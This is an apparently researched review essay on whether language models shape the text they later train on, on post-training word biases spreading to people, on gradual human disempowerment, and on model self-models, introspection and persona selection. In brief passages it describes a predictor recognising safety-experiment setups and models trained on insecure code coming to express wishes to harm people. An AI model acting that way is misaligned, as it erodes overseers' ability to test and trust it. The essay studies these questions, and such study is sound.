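A model with a real incentive to influence the text would instead use A about a third of the time, because its loss is lowest when B is more dominant and the text slightly more predictable. This would lower its loss only from 0.673 nats, at an unbiased 40%, to 0.669. In this case the incentive is tiny and opposes the bias, which favors A. A model's success in spreading its habits is therefore poor evidence that it has learned to make the world predictable.

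### Where would the bias come from?

In a comment on the 2023 post, janus raised the same question in terms of active inference. To behave in a goal-directed way, an active inference system needs something like an optimism bias, so that it predicts good futures and acts to bring them about. Janus wasn't sure where animals get this bias.

Janus then proposed using the bias to align AI. Developers would make the model believe that everything will turn out fine by humanity's true values, close the loop, and rely on the model's drive to reduce prediction error to bring most of that about. Janus admitted that this still requires solving the full alignment problem, since someone has to get those values into the belief. Kulveit agreed about the optimism bias, which he traced in animals to fixed priors, and suggested a different target for alignment. A helpful system would aim for the *user's* predictions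 to come true, and would have a fixed prior that the user likes the results. This might keep the system from granting a wish in a bizarre way the user never expected.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposed writing such preferences in plain language, separately from the system's beliefs, so that people can inspect them. Wen reported no experiments. Preferences written this way would be easier to check than ones spread across a network's weights, but the system might not follow them.

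Kulveit told Filan that if post-training makes some of a model's beliefs fixed, the model might pull the rest of the internet's text toward those beliefs. He saw this as a more formal version of the common worry that chatbots will impose their creators' politics on society. Filan objected that anyone can undo a large model's safety fine-tuning for under a hundred dollars, so he found it hard to believe that fine-tuning creates anything fundamental. Kulveit accepted that the effect of fine-tuning is "way more shallow" than the human case. A person builds a whole world model around a few bodily needs, while developers train the predictor first and try to patch it afterwards.

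Filan's objection weakens the analogy with body temperature, but it does little to counter the claim that a model would pull the world toward its predictions. In the phrasing example, how easily someone could have removed the model's bias doesn't matter, because the bias only has to be present while people use the model, and most people use a model as its developer released it.

Juzek and Ward (2025) provide direct evidence that post-training creates biases of this kind. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, they had two versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through post-training. The first used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the second used it 51.4 times. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first, and 813 of those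 were also more frequent in its output than in the human abstracts.

The two versions differed in other ways too, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether human raters could be the source of the favoured words, as *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had suggested. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The participants compared pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, and in 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings, the participant preferred the abstract with more of the words. This preference is slight, but training on very large numbers of such ratings could plausibly turn it into a strong habit. Training each new generation of models on similar ratings would also restore the habit, which is necessary for a lasting pull.

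### Do people and later models pick up the bias?

The best evidence that people change their habits comes from speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, in a dataset since extended to April 2026. It compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

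They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice. The experiment rules out the possibility that the chatbot merely reflected a change already under way, but it covers only a single session.

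But the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the baseline in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. The public had come to see the word as a mark of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it much less. Some other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. The rise and fall of "delve" is the closest these studies come to showing the full feedback loop, which in this case corrected the bias instead of strengthening it. But the correction probably depended on people noticing the word, and they may never notice a subtler habit of reasoning or emphasis.

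Yakura and colleagues didn't test whether the changed speech affects later models, but they point out that human language has so far served as an outside anchor for models that train on other models' text. In the phrasing example, the anchor is the human 40%, which brings the text back once the bias is gone. If people's phrasing shifts too, the text won't return to where it started.

Two further experiments each cover another link. In *AI–AI Bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues at ACS and elsewhere had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films. In each pair, a human had written one description and a language model the other. The models tended to pick the option with the AI-written description, and more often than human raters did. If AI assistants increasingly decide what people read and buy, this preference would raise the share of AI-written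 text that gets through (the 30% in the phrasing example). The study did not retrain any model on the results of these choices.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI shapes the models trained on it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them. The researchers added the text themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a deployed model would produce enough such text to shape its successor.

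### Influence on the scale of a society

Kulveit's later work is about institutions rather than words. In the 2024 interview with Filan, he argued that firms and states treat people decently partly because they depend on human thinking, which gives people bargaining power, and that people lose this power as these organisations move more of their thinking to AI. He compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan pointed to Norway and Australia as exceptions. Kulveit replied that countries which build good institutions before they find the resources may turn out differently.

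*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit wrote with Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and others, develops this into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. All three have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they need human workers, audiences and citizens. AI could replace people in each role step by step, without a sudden takeover or an AI that seeks power. Losses of human influence in one area would make losses in the others harder to correct. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws.

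Competition drives this change, since an organisation that keeps humans in roles AI could fill more cheaply falls behind. The argument doesn't depend on a model reducing its prediction error by changing the world, so it could be right even if the 2023 prediction is wrong. Both apply to culture, where AI systems could come to write, select and respond to much of what people read. In the phrasing example, human habits keep the phrasing stable only because people still write 70% of the text.

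## Does feedback from its own actions give a model a sense of self?

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* also predicts that tighter feedback will make models more self-aware. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that a system that influences its surroundings needs to model where its own actions come from, so it will probably develop some concept of a self. A model that only receives text can treat all of it as someone else's. When some of the text is its own output or a reply to it, the model will predict that text better if it tracks which parts it caused.

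Self-awareness here means a model's testable abilities to distinguish its own text from other text, identify what kind of system it is, and predict its own behavior. These abilities imply nothing about consciousness, and they need not develop together. For example, a model might predict its own answers well but give the wrong name when a user asks who it is.

### Finding yourself on camera

Kulveit explained the idea to Filan with a thought experiment. Imagine that you are somewhere in a large building and can see only the feeds from hundreds of security cameras. You could learn the building's layout, but you would struggle to work out which person on the screens is you. The quickest solution is to wave your hand and look for the person who waves. A model that only learns to predict existing text can't do the equivalent, which would be to act and then observe the result.

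Filan replied that you could instead look for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed and added that you could look for someone in a blue coat and headphones if you knew you were wearing them. He expected such methods to be slower and less reliable than waving. Similarly, a model that has learned from text how language models are trained and how they write can infer, while in use, that it is probably one of them.

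The prediction is hard to test because the web has far more text about AI than it did in 2023. Newer models could be better at locating themselves for that reason, even if they had never observed any effects of their own outputs.

Descriptions can also pick out the wrong person, for example if many people in the building wear blue coats. Language models make this mistake with their own names. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, found that more than a third gave another model's name at least once. A larger survey from mid-2026, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Some models kept giving the same wrong name. For example, models in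 Moonshot's Kimi K2 family called themselves Claude in at least 95% of their wrong answers.

These mistakes probably have several causes, all involving the text models are trained on. One is the amount of text about ChatGPT, which Kulveit had already blamed in 2024. Developers may also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. One commenter noted that some models trained on text from before 2022 call themselves Siri or Alexa if nobody gives them a name.

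The surveys support Kulveit's view that models infer who they are from text. They provide little evidence about feedback, because a wrong name rarely has consequences. A Python program runs the same way whether the model that wrote it identifies as Claude or as Kimi, so practice at programming does not correct the name.

### From layers to a central character

Kulveit developed the idea of a model's self in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (December 2024), which he wrote with Claude's help and based mainly on his conversations with language models. The surface layer produces near-reflexive responses, such as stock refusals. Beneath it, the character layer makes some responses far more likely than others, much as readers of *The Lord of the Rings* don't expect Gandalf to propose industrialising Gondor. The deepest layer, the predictive ground, is the text predictor itself, which models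 the user as well as the assistant.

Kulveit argued that it matters which layer becomes self-aware. A self-aware character could notice gaps in its reasoning and pursue goals more coherently, but it could also come to care about people. He suspected that the ground layer, the predictor beneath the character, could also become self-aware by "noticing its presence in its sensory inputs". This applies the 2023 prediction to the predictor alone, and he expected a self-aware predictor to be much harder to understand. For example, a character might take a safety experiment at face value while the predictor recognised the whole setup, including documents it had written. Kulveit called this a "pet idea" and acknowledged that nobody has the tools to verify such a model.

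In July 2025, Kulveit connected the layers to active inference. The ground layer predicts what Claude would say the same way it predicts what Barack Obama would say, using what it has learned about each. Post-training sharpens its prediction of Claude. Kulveit thought post-training probably also makes the model identify more with the character, because it contains closed loops. He suggested that human brains are harder to move out of character because most of what they observe is first-person data about that one character.

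That December, he went further in a comment on *A case for model persona research*, a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda that described the underlying model as simply a simulator. Kulveit replied that this no longer fits well, because huge amounts of reinforcement learning on agentic tasks expose models to the outcomes of their actions, which "necessarily" moves them out of the pure simulator category. In his view, a current model can still play any persona but also has a central "I", which puts it somewhere between a simulator and a human. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar had labelled the same prediction speculative.

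Kulveit gave his fullest argument for this in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (April 2026). The philosopher David Chalmers had argued on Twitter that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, pointed out that the same model can also write John F. Kennedy's side of a transcript and state that he was born in 1917. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, so Lindsey asked what makes the assistant different.

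Kulveit answered that a model's experience would fit only one of the two characters. A model that believed it was Kennedy would soon find that it couldn't sign a cheque or phone his wife, as the real Kennedy could, and that it knew programming languages he never learned. But a model that believes it is an AI assistant will encounter the users, Python interpreters and memory files it expects.

He listed four sources of evidence from which a model can form a self-model:

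- Developers describe the character in post-training, and partly decide what it is. Before Anthropic chose the name Claude, there was no fact about the name to discover.
- The pre-training data contain a great deal of text by and about language models.
- In reinforcement learning, the model acts and then observes the results.
- The model may be able to use its own internal states as evidence, possibly even during pre-training.

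Kulveit argued that the last three push self-models toward accuracy wherever the evidence bears on them, while developers can choose the rest. Only the third requires an action loop, so he now gives feedback a smaller role than the camera example suggests.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026) proposes a social origin for the self-model. To satisfy users, a model has to predict what they expect of it, which means modelling itself as they see it. The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The definition of a goal does not yet cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

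### The persona selection model

Lindsey's question about Kennedy reflects a rival account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have written it. On this account, a model can describe itself accurately without having observed any effect of its actions. The Assistant knows that it is an AI because being one is part of the character, and it behaves like one partly because it can resemble the many AIs in the training text.

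The account explains some puzzling results. Models trained to insert security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts had asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. In another experiment, a model learned to behave as a character from descriptions alone. Researchers trained it on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

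*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the models, where it found a direction in their internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles the Assistant. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models seem to forget that they were AI assistants. The same direction exists in versions of the models trained only to predict text, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Another study found that fewer than 1% of the internal features it examined were specific to the post-trained model.

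According to Marks and colleagues, training would work this way because pre-training has already given the model a flexible ability to simulate agents, and nearly all post-training examples are dialogues that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written. Adapting a character the model can already simulate is therefore a simpler way to fit those examples than building a new agent from scratch.

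Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and report one result that doesn't fit its strictest form. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task Claude likes (heads) and a harmful one (tails). Claude completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the version trained only on text typically gave each outcome a probability of about half. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. The result is equally consistent with Kulveit's idea of a central character.

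They also expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, which is close to what Kulveit claims has already happened. But they had no sense that it became less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This counts somewhat against his "necessarily", though it is an impression they did not measure.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

The accounts agree that developers choose much of the character and that models learn about AI by reading. They disagree about how special the Assistant is. In the persona selection model, the Assistant is one character among many, and training has made it the default. *The Artificial Self* (2026), which Kulveit co-wrote, compares a model to a person learning who they are from past behaviour and reflection. The comparison implies that a self-model is more than a choice from a fixed set of personalities.

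In *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Kulveit proposed a test in which developers tell a model that it is Kennedy and then use reinforcement learning to train it on many coding tasks. He thinks it would be fairly difficult to end up with a system that still modelled itself as a president in the 1960s.

But the persona selection model might predict the same outcome. Kennedy is an unlikely author of thousands of Python programs, so each successful program would be evidence for a different character. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could train a second copy of the model on transcripts of the first one's work, so that it read the same code and results without having acted. If both copies stopped identifying as Kennedy at the same rate, acting would have made no difference. The best measure would be how accurately the model predicts its own behaviour, because Kulveit expects true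 and false self-models to differ most in this respect.

One commenter objected that Kulveit treats the model and its character as one thing. The model could correctly represent that it is a language model playing Kennedy, while the character still believed he was president. Asking "Who are you?" would then reveal only the character's belief. Kulveit had already drawn much the same distinction in the three-layer model.

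*Models differ in identity propensities*, a follow-up to *The Artificial Self*, tested whether models accept any identity they are given. The researchers gave 15 models a description of what they were and asked them to rate switching to other descriptions on a scale from −2 to +2. A description that equated the model with its weights received an average rating of +0.59, and a complete rewording of it received +0.58. A version with built-in contradictions received −1.72. Two early versions of GPT-4 gave ratings closer to neutral, as one would expect of a simulator that treats all roles alike.

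The newer models' greater selectivity fits Kulveit's view that self-models become less arbitrary as models develop. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in ability and training data, and developers have trained some of them to describe themselves in particular ways. The experiment cannot show which of these differences made the newer models more selective.

### Before and after post-training

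Comparing one model at successive stages of training removes some of these differences. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models respond differently to their own text. They measured the entropy of each prediction, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06.

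Five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy when reading its own answers. One model writing more predictable text can't explain this, because all five would then have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

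*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a different test, which added a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. After post-training, it detected 10.8% of injections at one strength and gave no false alarms.

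Both studies also tested models from the OLMo family, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

| Training stage | What the model learns from | Lower entropy on its own text? | Detects injected concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Existing text | No | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Only in the assistant's turn | No |
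| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for its own answers | Yes, by a slightly wider margin | Yes |

Both abilities appeared before reinforcement learning, the first stage at which the model learned from the results of its own outputs. Detecting injections depended on the contrast between better and worse answers. When the researchers trained the fine-tuned OLMo model on 5,000 preference pairs, its detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false alarm rate. When they trained it only on the better answers, its detection rate stayed 13.5 points below its false alarm rate.

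These results are evidence against the claim that a model needs feedback from its own actions to recognise itself. Feedback may still have an effect, since reinforcement learning widened the entropy gap. But reinforcement learning also added training of every other kind, so the wider gap is weak evidence for feedback. Kulveit's December 2025 claim was specifically about agentic training, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test models on agentic tasks. They also leave open whether training on a model's own outputs could produce a different kind of self-recognition.

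The entropy result may not require much of a self-model either. Even before post-training, a model's entropy falls as it reads a run of predictable tokens, and its own text is usually predictable to it. This could explain part of the effect.

Other experiments produced self-knowledge without any action loop. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then predict which word it would use, although its training had included no questions about itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour. It did better than a stronger model trained on the same records of that behaviour. This suggests that the model can draw on something about itself that the records don't contain, but both models learned from records, so the comparison doesn't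 test the effect of feedback.

Models' reports about themselves also depend on whether they are willing to answer. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the greatest introspective awareness in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that suppressing the activity behind refusals in Gemma raised the share of injections it detected from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. A rise in self-reports from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that developers have stopped training models to deny having inner states.

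Asvin G. and Lindsey also ran the experiment most like waving at a camera. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". When they asked whether someone had written the beginning of the answer, the model usually said yes. They then replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a prompt that had asked for haggis. The probability that it said yes fell below 1%, as it did in three of the four other subjects they tested this way.

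The model was evidently comparing what it was going to write with the text that appeared. A person watching the screens makes the same kind of comparison when they check whether the hand that moved is the one they meant to move. But Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this ability only after post-training, so nobody knows whether feedback produced it.
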